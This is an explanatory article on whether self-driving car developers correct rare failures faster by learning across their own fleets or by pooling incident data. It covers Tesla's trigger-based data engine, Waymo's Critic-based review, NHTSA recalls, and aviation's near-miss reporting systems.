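# Learning from incidents in deployed autonomous systems: whether sharing crash data corrects rare failures faster

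## What it means for a fleet to learn from an incident

Companies that run self-driving cars record what their cars do, including when a car crashes, nearly crashes or breaks a traffic rule. A developer (a company that builds and updates an autonomous system) can use such a recording to change the software across its fleet, which is all the deployed units that run its software. This practice is called fleet learning. It matters most for the long tail, the many situations that are each rare, often too rare to come up in test driving, but together make up much of the risk. It is an open question whether developers would correct failures in these situations sooner if they also shared their records with one another. Most of the evidence on this question comes from robotaxis, which are taxis with an automated driving system, hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits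 and without a human driver.

Elon Musk described fleet learning in October 2015, when Tesla, the electric-car maker he runs, switched on its Autopilot driver-assistance software. When a reporter asked what set Autopilot apart from the systems other car makers were working on, Musk said, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*).

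According to Fehrenbacher, Tesla's cars sent driving data to the company over a wireless connection. Tesla used the data to train its algorithms, tested the result and sent it to the cars in a software update, so no car learned anything by itself. Musk was also talking about ordinary driving, where each customer who used Autopilot became a kind of trainer by supplying examples of how to steer or change lanes. Lane changes happen constantly, but a crash with an odd cause may happen only once. The claim that a whole fleet will drive better because of one such crash goes well beyond what Musk's example supports.

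Fleets still learn differently from human drivers. Someone who pulls out in front of a motorcycle and narrowly avoids a crash will probably look twice at that junction for years, but the other drivers in the city won't. Traffic engineers and legislators learn from human crashes and rebuild junctions or change the rules, but they can't give every driver a new habit. A developer can do something close to that for its fleet, and it can draw on far more experience than any one person has. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's self-driving company, equates its 270 million driverless miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. The drawback is that a fault in the shared software is present in every car until the developer removes it, whereas one person's blind spot affects only their own driving.

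### Three arrangements that go by the name of sharing

Vehicles in one fleet share data through their developer, which is the case Musk had in mind. The developer holds the recordings, knows the software that produced the failure, and can send the correction to every car without anyone else's agreement.

Pooling means that different developers share incident data. Their cars differ in sensors and software, so they have to decide whether to share the raw recording, a description of the scene, or an explanation of what went wrong. Musk raised a similar commercial idea in 2015, when he said that Tesla might sell its mapping data to other car companies, though maps are easier to sell than records of a company's own crashes.

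In the United States, developers must also send crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, which can publish them or act on them. Anyone can read the published information, but it may lack detail. Waymo bases its public safety statistics on these reports and lists the report numbers so that outside researchers can repeat the analysis. Counts of crashes by city, severity and type are enough to check a crash rate, but an engineer at a rival company needs a reconstruction of the scene to work out whether her own cars would have crashed in the same spot.

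When the regulator acts on an incident, its action applies to one developer. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation that October, listed a single incident that the agency had learned of from a media report. A driverless Waymo in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, then driven around the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. The investigation covered only Waymo's system. Other developers could choose to read the file and test their own cars in the same situation.

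### Incidents, failure types and exposure

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 driverless taxis in one city, and one night a taxi drives over a fire hose firefighters have laid across the street. This is an incident, meaning a crash, near miss or clear rule violation by a deployed system. An incident does not have to be serious. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported to NHTSA, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the collision changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour.

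The developer's engineers find that the software mistook the hose for a painted road marking. A week later, another taxi drives over a thick cable at a street fair for the same reason. The two incidents look different but belong to one failure type, a set of incidents with a single underlying cause that one correct fix would remove. Then a taxi recognises a hose but runs over it because the software rates hard braking in front of a van as the greater danger. The damage is the same as on the first night, but the fix for misread hoses would not prevent it.

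Real filings do not always separate failure types. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form Waymo submitted in July 2026, the company wrote that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. By the definition above, these are two failure types. The distinction matters because Waymo filed again in November 2026 over cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The earlier correction fell short if the causes were the same, but if they were new, Waymo had found another failure in the long tail.

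Exposure is the number of miles or encounters in which a failure could have appeared. If the invented fleet drives a million miles a week and comes across a hose or cable on the road once every 250,000 miles, its exposure to this failure type is four encounters a week. NHTSA reasoned from exposure in the school-bus case. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, so the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before the one it knew of, in Atlanta. Austin's school district later documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), though some of these may have happened after the Atlanta incident.

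### From an incident to a changed fleet

Between the first crushed hose and a fleet that no longer drives over hoses lie seven stages:

1. Occurrence: a vehicle meets the situation and fails in it.
2. Detection: somebody notices. A hard collision is difficult to miss, but a rule violation that hurts nobody may pass as a normal trip.
3. Diagnosis: engineers work out the cause, and with it the failure type.
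4. Change: they alter the software, or the conditions under which the cars may drive.
5. Validation: they test whether the change works and whether it has caused a regression, which is a fault that an update introduces or brings back.
6. Deployment: the developer sends the update to all vehicles.
7. Check: the developer or a regulator looks at later driving to see whether the failure has stopped.

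A claim that sharing makes learning "faster" could mean that a fleet encounters a rare failure sooner, finds its cause sooner, or validates a fix sooner. More miles shorten the wait for a first occurrence but don't by themselves speed up validation. Another company's diagnosis might save engineers weeks of work on the cause but still leave them all of their own testing to do.

Even for a single crash, the time a fleet takes to learn depends on which later event is counted as the endpoint. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news item that summarises Waymo's filing, describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The robotaxi stopped on an officer's signal. Cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and crashed. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September,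 about four months after the crash. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished the update on 6 November, six months after the crash, and filed the matter with NHTSA on 19 November. Any of these three intervals could be cited as the time Waymo took to learn from the crash, but none of them shows that the update works.

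The school-bus correction ran into trouble at that last stage. Waymo said it had finished updating all affected vehicles in November 2025, about two months after the Atlanta incident. Most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after that, so in November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. By Waymo's account, then, violations may have continued for about four months after the last car received the fix.

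### What developers change, and what a recall is

To make the change at the fourth stage, a developer can retrain a model or edit rules or code by hand. In retraining, engineers add recordings of hoses and cables to the training data and fit the model again. This may also improve how the car handles objects that nobody thought of, such as a rope or a fallen branch. But it may cause harm by shifting behaviour in situations that have nothing to do with hoses, and nobody can tell what the new behaviour is by reading the model, as they could with a rule. A hand edit, such as making the car stop for any long, low object across its lane, is easier to inspect and usually narrower in effect.

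An operational restriction keeps vehicles out of certain places, times or weather without changing how they drive. The invented developer could bar its taxis from any street where the fire brigade is at work, and could do so the same night. Waymo used restrictions when its cars had trouble with flooded roads. NHTSA (2026) recorded that the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing the full correction.

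The response to closed freeway lanes also began with a restriction. According to AutoSpies' summary, Waymo's filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country while it worked on a correction. If a restriction counts as learning, the fleet learned within weeks, but at the end of November it was still waiting for a correction that would let the cars handle a closed lane. Restrictions also reduce exposure, because cars that stay off freeways make no new recordings of closed freeway lanes. The developer must then get its evidence from simulation, test tracks or cars with a human at the wheel.

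In US practice, the change that corrects a safety defect is called the remedy, and it is usually a software update to all vehicles. A recall is the formal notice in which a manufacturer declares the defect to NHTSA and describes the remedy. Cars recalled for a software fault don't go back to a workshop. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) announced a recall of software that was no longer on the road. After two incidents in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 12 January 2024, and it filed the recall in February. The recall and remedy dates can be far apart in either direction, as the two recalls of November 2026 show. Waymo filed one after it had completed the remedy and the other before it had a remedy. Recall dates are therefore a poor measure of how fast a developer corrects its failures, although they are public and easy to collect.

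### How much driving there is to learn from

Waymo has by far the most driverless experience in the United States. In October 2025 NHTSA estimated its fleet at 2,000 vehicles and put its driving at about two million miles a week. By March 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), or between four and five human lifetimes of driving. Its cumulative total rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March to 271.3 million at the end of June, about 3.9 million a week. Those totals cover five metropolitan areas, and Waymo has since opened in others. The November recalls covered the whole driverless fleet, which was 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End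 Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

Tesla's figures need more care because the company counts different kinds of miles. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's claim that its robotaxis had driven that distance without a human supervisor in the car by July 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) puts the total at one million by 3 September, so the fleet was adding roughly 100,000 miles a week over the summer. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that this may include supervised trips, and cites a crowd-sourced tracker that counts more than 1,300 vehicles. If all ten million miles were unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged about seven times its summer weekly mileage since September.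 None of these counts includes customers' own cars, which also send data to Tesla.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had driven nearly two million autonomous miles by March 2026, according to CNA's *Zoox to widen US robotaxi footprint with San Francisco, Vegas expansion*. Waymo was driving that far every half week. Baidu and other Chinese companies also run driverless taxis, mostly on roads where no American fleet operates.

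Because developers' mileage differs so widely, one may encounter a rare failure regularly while another has yet to see it. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars would encounter a failure that occurs once in ten million miles about every two and a half weeks. Zoox's entire record up to March 2026 covers less than a fifth of that ten million miles.

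## The view that one developer's fleet is enough

A developer whose cars run into a once-in-ten-million-mile failure every few weeks has little obvious reason to ask its competitors for their recordings. Its own recordings are also easier to use. Engineers can replay one through the software that made the mistake, reproduce the failure, test a fix on the same scene and, if it works, send the fix to every car. A competitor's recording comes from different sensors, so they can't replay it as directly.

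Tesla has made this argument for years. Andrej Karpathy, who then led its self-driving AI work, told a computer-vision conference in June 2021 that Tesla controls everything from the car and its chips to the neural networks and the machines that train them. "There's no third party that is holding you back," he said, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). At an investor event in April 2019, transcribed in pharath's *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, he also argued that progress on rare situations is proportional to how often a company's cars encounter them, and that Tesla's cars encountered them far more often than anyone else's.

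The second argument also favours sharing data. If progress were proportional to encounters, two companies that combined their recordings would both progress faster, even if one of them were Tesla. Anyone who thinks one fleet is enough must therefore also believe that a big fleet already records more than its developer can use, and that the slow part is finding the right clips, labelling them and testing the result. Tesla's own account of that work gives this some support.

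### Tesla's data engine

Tesla calls its learning cycle the data engine. The cycle starts in customers' cars, where Tesla runs a new neural network in "shadow mode" alongside the one in use. The new network makes predictions from the camera images but can't steer or brake. In 2019, when Tesla was collecting data from 425,000 customers' cars, Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* explained that the computer works out what Autopilot would have done and compares it with what the driver did. If the driver slowed for a van and the software would have kept its speed, Tesla's engineers may want to see the clip.

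The engineers choose which clips they get by writing triggers, which are conditions that make a car save and upload a clip. Karpathy's team turned clips of failures into tests for later versions of the network, then used triggers to collect more scenes like them. The team labelled the new clips, added them to the training data, retrained the network and returned it to shadow mode, where it made fewer mistakes or different ones. The team then repeated the process.

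Labelling recordings by hand is expensive, but sometimes later events in a recording make it possible to label the earlier images automatically. Tesla wanted its cars to detect earlier when another vehicle was about to cut into their lane. Its engineers collected clips from the fleet in which a vehicle had cut in, and automatically labelled the images from before it crossed as showing a car about to do so. Karpathy said in 2019 that Tesla could get about half a million images this way. In shadow mode, the new network raised false alarms over cars that only drifted towards the line, and it missed some real cut-ins. Both kinds of mistake triggered further uploads, and Tesla let the network influence the driving only once the error rates were acceptable.

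The data engine's best-documented run dates from 2021, when Tesla was removing radar from its cars and needed its networks to judge distance and speed from cameras alone. The team spent four months developing triggers, according to TechTalks; Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* puts the number at 221. Some fired when two cameras disagreed, or when a camera disagreed with the radar. Others picked out scenes that engineers expected to be hard, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on top. After seven rounds in shadow mode, Tesla had one million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects. Large networks, too slow to run in a car, did much of the labelling, using later images in a clip to interpret earlier ones. People corrected the results.

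These are Tesla's figures, and they measure the work that went in. They don't show how many failure types the seven rounds removed.

### A bicycle on the back of a car

In 2019, Karpathy gave the example of a car with a bicycle on its rack. Tesla's network had learned to detect cars and bicycles, so it reported one of each. That was accurate in a way, but it was bad information for the path-planning software, because a bicycle on a rack can't turn off or stop by itself. Tesla searched its fleet for images like the few it had of the mistake. Its staff labelled each match as a single car and retrained the network, which by Karpathy's account more or less fixed the problem.

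Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, sets out how such a search can work and mentions bicycles on cars. Engineers start with a small set of example images, perhaps 100 or 1,000. This is too few to train a large network, but every car already has one running. Partway through its calculation, that network has reduced the camera image to a list of numbers, say 1,024 of them, that describe features of the scene. The trigger gives each number a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

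score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b

The x's are the network's numbers for the current image. The weights w and the constant b come from training on the example images. A score near 1 indicates a bicycle on a car, and a score near −1 indicates anything else. If the score passes a threshold such as 0.5, the car uploads the image. Engineers can add conditions, such as a limit of one image every 30 minutes. Because the trigger is tiny and doesn't change the driving software, Tesla can send it out without a full update, and the patent describes cars starting to collect images within minutes.

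Tesla used the same method for partly hidden stop signs. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that engineers trained a detector on the images they already had, sent it to the fleet and got back tens of thousands of new examples.

The method gets harder as the scene gets rarer. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a bicycle on a car, and the trigger fires on 80% of those images and on 0.1% of all others. Out of a million images, Tesla would receive 80 correct images and about 1,000 false matches, which a person could sort in an afternoon. If the scene appeared in only one image in ten million, the same trigger would return about 12,500 false matches for every correct image. Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but they would lose some of the few real examples. A fleet-wide search therefore works best for scenes that any one driver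 seldom sees but that turn up somewhere every day.

### What Tesla has said since

*Ashok Elluswamy* (2026) is a transcript of a February 2026 talk by Tesla's current head of AI. Elluswamy said that Tesla's whole fleet, most of it with people driving, can produce 500 years of driving data a day, or about 4.4 million hours. The million clips of 2021 come to roughly 2,800 hours, which today's fleet covers in under a minute. Elluswamy called most of this driving boring and said it would be a tremendous waste to collect everything and filter it afterwards. Tesla selects what to collect beforehand, and counts scenes such as a school bus or a crossing fire engine as interesting. EVBase, a vendor's blog, had described "smart data triggers" for rare cases in its summary of Tesla's statements from October 2025.

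The 2021 outline still holds, but the network that learns from the clips has changed. Tesla now uses a single end-to-end network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration. Nobody has to label a car with a bicycle on the back as one object, because the network learns from what a human driver did in that scene or from rewards for good driving. Engineers find it harder to work out why such a network made a mistake, so Tesla has it produce extra outputs they can check, such as a 3D model of the scene or an explanation in words.

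Elluswamy also showed how Tesla checks a correction. An earlier version of the software had driven too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the human driver had taken over. Tesla ran a newer network on a recording of the scene, and in the replay the car kept its distance. When the new software steers differently, the cameras' view would differ from the recording, so Tesla has to generate the images. Elluswamy pointed out that the generated images had lost a stop sign. He considered this unimportant in that scene, but it would matter in a test of whether the car stops.

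In *Tesla*, the transcript of a June keynote, Elluswamy (2026) described a growing database of rare situations on which Tesla tests its software. He said the software was in 1.3 million vehicles and had driven over 10 billion miles. He also warned of a "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one failure causes another. His remedy was a single network large enough to learn from all the rare cases together, with good tests to catch anything that breaks.

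Drivers who record their own trips provide a rough outside check. Fortune (2025) reported in July that, in one such set of records, the latest public version of Tesla's software needed a critical takeover about every 340 miles. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog post, later estimated that version 14 went five to eight times as far between critical takeovers as version 13. Roth also found that one release, 14.3.2, had brought back phantom braking (braking for no reason) and navigation failures. He blamed a rewrite of the compiler, the program that prepares the software for the car's chips. More data on rare scenes would not have prevented that regression. The improvement from version 13 to 14 is large, but volunteers' totals can't show how much of it came from the data engine, or whether the rarest failures became less frequent.

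### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo has made the same promise as Tesla. In an early blog post, Waymo compared its updates to giving one car a driving lesson that teaches the whole fleet. The post's example was very heavy fog in San Francisco that had given the cars trouble. Waymo tested the situation on software it released shortly afterwards and found that the new version could drive through fog that thick.

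Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the company's current process, which has three main parts. The Driver is the software that drives the car. The Simulator creates artificial traffic for it to drive in. The Critic is an AI model that assesses how well it drove.

The Critic first reviews recordings of driverless trips and flags poor driving. With nobody at the wheel, the recordings contain no human takeover to copy, so Waymo generates better ways to handle each flagged event and trains the Driver on those. The Driver then goes through the event again in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. Finally, the new version goes through a safety review, and Waymo says it releases the software only if the review finds no unreasonable risk. Alongside this process, the Driver trains in the Simulator by reinforcement learning, a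 form of trial and error that rewards good driving and penalises bad.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, reports that the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Without a good Critic, Waymo writes, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The Critic looks for unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Reports from passengers and local residents feed into the same process.

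The two posts describe a process that one company can run without outside data. They give no figures for how many flagged events lead to a change, how long a change takes or how often the Critic misses a failure. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that he wanted the second post to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios observed that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start.

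### Miles with and without a human driver

Tesla's 10 billion miles are about 37 times Waymo's 270 million, but nearly all of them had a person behind the wheel. Waymo holds that no number of such miles can substitute for driverless ones. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that cars which need human supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis.

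It makes sense to treat shadow-mode, supervised and driverless miles differently, because they record different amounts of what follows from the software's decisions. In shadow mode, the car follows the human driver, whatever the software would have done. If the software would have crept forward at a junction while the driver waited, Tesla learns that the two disagreed, but not whether the cross traffic would have braked or what the software would have done next. When the software is driving and a supervisor takes over, Tesla sees the software's mistake up to that moment, but can't tell whether the car would have corrected itself half a second later. When a driverless car makes a mistake, there is no supervisor at the wheel to take over, so the recording shows everything that follows, including how other people react to a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

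But a takeover is also useful to engineers, because it marks the moment when something went wrong and often shows what the car should have done. Tesla collects takeovers from a fleet so large that it may encounter a rare scene many times before Waymo encounters it once. Waymo also relied heavily on human-driven miles until its driverless mileage exceeded them. Each company now argues for the kind of miles it has most of, and neither has published a comparison of how much its software improves per mile of each kind.

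### Failures that nobody has described

The main objection to relying on triggers is that an engineer has to describe what the system failed to recognise. Tesla could search for bicycles on cars because somebody had already noticed the double detection. When an audience member asked Karpathy in 2021 whether Tesla could write triggers automatically, he called it "a very tricky scenario". He said a general trigger wouldn't match the particular ways the network fails, and that it takes a person to realise that entering or leaving a tunnel might be hard.

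The patent's method has a related limit, because its trigger uses only the numbers that the car's own network produces. If the network produces the same numbers for an overturned trailer as for an empty road, no choice of weights can separate them. The patent partly addresses this by letting Tesla's server request images from every nearby car, whatever its trigger score, once enough cars have sent images from the same place. That helps only if some cars recognised the object from a better angle.

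Tesla's better reply is that many triggers don't need a description of the scene. The possible conditions listed in the patent include braking, sharp steering and automated driving being switched off. A car doesn't have to recognise a mattress on the motorway to record that its driver swerved. Disagreement between cameras can also be a trigger. If one camera detects a pedestrian and another with the same view doesn't, at least one result is wrong, and engineers can work out which later.

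These triggers cover many failures, but they have gaps. In 2021 Tesla's software could compare camera and radar, but it now uses only cameras. Takeovers and comparisons with the driver require a driver, so Tesla loses both triggers in its robotaxis, where a missed failure is most dangerous. The triggers can also miss failures that happen smoothly. For example, a car that overlooks a school bus's stop arm and passes at a steady speed may not brake hard, swerve or register any disagreement.

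Waymo's Critic is better suited to a failure like that, because it can check a trip against traffic law even if nothing dramatic happened. It also reviews the trip afterwards, with more time than the Driver had. But it isn't fully independent of the Driver. According to Waymo, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying AI model, which Waymo trains further for each job. If that model has never learned what a particular hand signal means, the Driver may fail to respond to the signal and the Critic may fail to flag the error. Passengers and residents don't have the same gaps in knowledge as the model, but they can report only what they happen to see.

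## The view that developers should pool their incident data

Another company's cars may expose a failure that a developer's own triggers and reviewing software have missed. Jesse Krompier, a lawyer, argued in 2017 that US law should therefore make developers share their safety data. He pointed to a fatal crash in 2016, when the sensors of a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a lorry's white trailer from the bright sky. Tesla said it had fixed the problem but gave no details of the fault or the fix. According to Chicago Policy Review's *A Data-Sharing Framework To Ensure Self-Driving Cars Are Road-Ready*, Krompier feared that companies dealing with accidents one at a time would produce cars that each handle some unusual situations but not others.

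Small fleets would gain the most from pooling. Waymo's recordings probably contain situations that Zoox's cars, with their far lower mileage, won't encounter for years. Waymo's data has gaps too, such as roads that only Chinese companies' taxis use. How much time pooling would save depends on how the miles are divided among the companies.

There is also an ethical argument for sharing data. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) treats road testing as an experiment on the public. A passenger can accept the risk before getting in, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car has not agreed to it. US rules for medical research require scientists to keep risks low and to distribute benefits and burdens fairly. A company that conceals a dangerous situation falls short of those principles, because it makes its competitors' testing more dangerous than necessary and exposes the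 public to the same risk again. Sharing the data would bring some of the safety benefit sooner to people who never chose the risk.

Alain Kornhauser, who ran Princeton University's driverless-vehicle programme, argued for sharing data more bluntly in 2018. That March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and five days later a Tesla on Autopilot was in a fatal crash in California. Kornhauser didn't think a crash Uber had caused should give it a safety advantage over its competitors. "If they want to protect their intellectual property, they shouldn't crash on public roads," he said, according to Transport Topics' *Driverless Tech Companies Face Scrutiny Over Safety Transparency*.

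These arguments rest on the idea that safety knowledge should be a public good, which one company can use without leaving less for the others. If a developer tells its competitors that autonomous cars can misidentify fire hoses as road markings, its own cars still avoid hoses. It loses only its lead, and supporters of pooling think no company should have a lead in basic safety.

### Recordings, findings, scenarios and model updates

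Supporters disagree about what developers should share. Kornhauser wanted Uber to publish the video, radar and lidar (laser range measurements) from the seconds before the crash, and the "logic trails", the record of what the software computed. Goedicke and colleagues want developers to share more data about more serious events. For ordinary driving, developers would share enough to show how their cars treat other road users. When a safety driver had to take over, they would give competitors enough detail to reconstruct the scene and test their own software on it. After a collision, developers would share as much data as possible.

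They would also set a deadline of one to two weeks after an incident. But two weeks is often too short to diagnose the failure, so a developer that met the deadline might be able to share what happened but not why.

Suppose the developer whose taxi drove over a fire hose decides to warn its competitors. Sharing the raw recording would preserve the most information. Competitors' engineers could study the hose as the cameras recorded it and might notice something the first developer had overlooked, such as wet asphalt that made the hose shine like paint. But the recording would also expose the most sensitive information, including where the sensors sit, how well they work, and the faces of bystanders. A logic trail would reveal how the software ranks hazards.

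A written finding could be a single sentence: "Our software mistook a hose for a painted line." That is quick to read and reveals little about the company's technology, but it admits a fault. It also leaves out the lighting, distance and angle, so a competitor can't recreate the event. Companies can also make a finding too vague to use. California requires a report whenever a test driver takes over, and Goedicke and colleagues found that Waymo described the cause in many of its reports as "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances".

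The developer could instead turn the recording into a scenario, a description of a driving situation that other companies can run in their own simulators. It would list the road layout, the weather, and the position and speed of each road user over time. Standard formats such as OpenSCENARIO let engineers move a scenario from one simulator to another. The developer could share the scene without revealing its sensors or software. *This is the next step on the road to a safe self-driving future*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2019, proposed pooling scenarios for this reason. Its author worked at Deepen AI, which had an interest in the proposal's success because it was leading the project with the Forum and launching Safety Pool, an exchange that would reward companies for contributing scenarios.

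Scenarios work well for reproducing bad decisions. In the second hose incident, the software recognised the hose but drove over it to avoid braking hard in front of a van. A competitor could place its own car between a simulated hose and a simulated van and see what it does. The first incident is harder to share this way because the software failed when the hose looked like paint, and a basic simulator gives the driving software the hose already labelled as a hose. The competitor's car would stop and pass the test, even if its cameras would have made the same mistake on the street. To reproduce that failure, the simulator would need realistic images of that hose on that street, and supplying them would be close to sharing the recording itself.

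Companies could also share what their networks have learned. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the same network on its own data and sends back the changed weights, the numbers that determine the network's output. The recordings stay at home. A central server then averages the weights:

w = (n₁/N)w₁ + (n₂/N)w₂ + … + (n_K/N)w_K

Here w₁ is the first participant's set of weights, n₁ is the number of examples it trained on, and N is the total number of examples across all K participants. Every participant receives the average and trains again.

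Federated learning hides the scenes better than the other methods, although researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct training examples from weight updates. But it is badly suited to rare failures at competing companies. Averaging the updates works only if everyone uses the same network design, which competitors don't. It also weakens the correction, because a developer that holds a tenth of the examples contributes only a tenth of its change to the average. Developers who receive the new weights can't tell that the change concerns hoses, so they don't know what to test.

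In 2025, researchers at New York University presented a way for cars to share what they learn without a central server. Cars exchange trained models when they come within about 100 metres of each other, and pass on models they received from cars they met earlier. One of the researchers told Discover Magazine that a car that has only driven in Manhattan could learn about Brooklyn this way. The method would help cars that already run compatible networks, but it doesn't solve the problem of sharing between developers.

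### How US aviation shares its near misses

Supporters of pooling usually cite aviation, which began sharing near misses after a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021).

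The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to run a reporting system because NASA had no part in punishing pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send it accounts of things that went wrong. In return, the FAA won't fine them or suspend their licence for a violation if it was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, they reported it within ten days, and they had no violation in the previous five years.

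According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If they find a hazard, they alert an organisation that can correct it, such as an airport or the FAA. They may phone the reporter with questions before they remove all identifying details. Reports selected for full analysis go into a public database, and the staff destroy the originals.

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. ASRS can't order anyone to act on an alert. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system considerably influenced changes such as the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but it also says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

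The effect of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is better documented. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and in 1997 the government, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed CAST to achieve it. Each member sent senior people who could commit their organisation to act.

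CAST started with crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. One team took ten detailed accident reports from several countries and broke each accident down into a sequence of events. The team proposed 106 ways to prevent the mistakes and omissions it found, and scored how well each would work. A second team judged which of them were affordable and practical and could start soon. CAST then agreed on a few projects and decided who would carry out each one, by when and at what cost. It repeated the process for landing accidents, loss of control, turbulence and runway collisions. By October 2007, its members had completed 40 of 65 projects.

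By the end of the 2007 budget year, CAST's analysts put the reduction in risk at 73%, at an estimated cost of $540 million over 13 years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part in CAST, reported the figure in AeroSafety World (2007). The analysts calculated it by reviewing past accidents and estimating how much each project would have reduced the risk of each one. The 73% is therefore the effect the projects should have, as judged by the people who chose them.

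The better-known figure of 83% is the fall in the actual fatality risk. NHTSA (2016) credited CAST with all of it. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) dates the fall to between 1998 and 2008 and attributes it to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The FAA's explanation is more believable, because airlines were replacing old aircraft throughout those years. There was also no comparison group without CAST, and nobody has worked out how much of the fall was due to sharing.

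Pooled flight data contributed little to CAST's part in the fall, however large that part was. The programme that pools the data, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), started in October 2007, when most of the fall had already happened. CAST's first studies used accident reports that investigators had already written. CAST added a joint analysis and a commitment from every member to act on it. For self-driving cars, the closest equivalent would be for developers to study published crash investigations together and agree on what each would change, without exchanging any recordings.

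ASIAS began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators. They send their employees' safety reports and recordings from routine flights to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which combines them with radar tracks, weather and other data. An airline can compare itself with the average but can't look up a competitor's data. NBAA, the business-aviation association, says many operators don't produce enough data alone to understand their own risks.

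One ASIAS study concerned the system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Pilots' reports showed that it sometimes raised alarms they considered false, and that they were starting to take it less seriously. Analysts identified the conditions that set off these alarms, CAST agreed on changes, and pilots then reported fewer of them. In 2014, CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident to prompt them. According to the FAA, the last 22 measures CAST had adopted by 2018 were based on ASIAS data. This is better evidence for pooling than the 83%, because analysts found these problems in the shared records.

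Finding a problem doesn't guarantee a quick fix. In 2022, Denver airport got a new approach path to keep aircraft landing on two parallel runways further apart, which ASIAS lists as the end of a decade-long effort. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners there in records from roughly the previous three years. The FAA had the data but had left the helicopter route in place.

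### The valve at Davis-Besse

The nuclear industry had a case similar to that of the two flights into Dulles. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. One gauge showed the water level rising, which misled the operators into cutting back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, and nobody was hurt.

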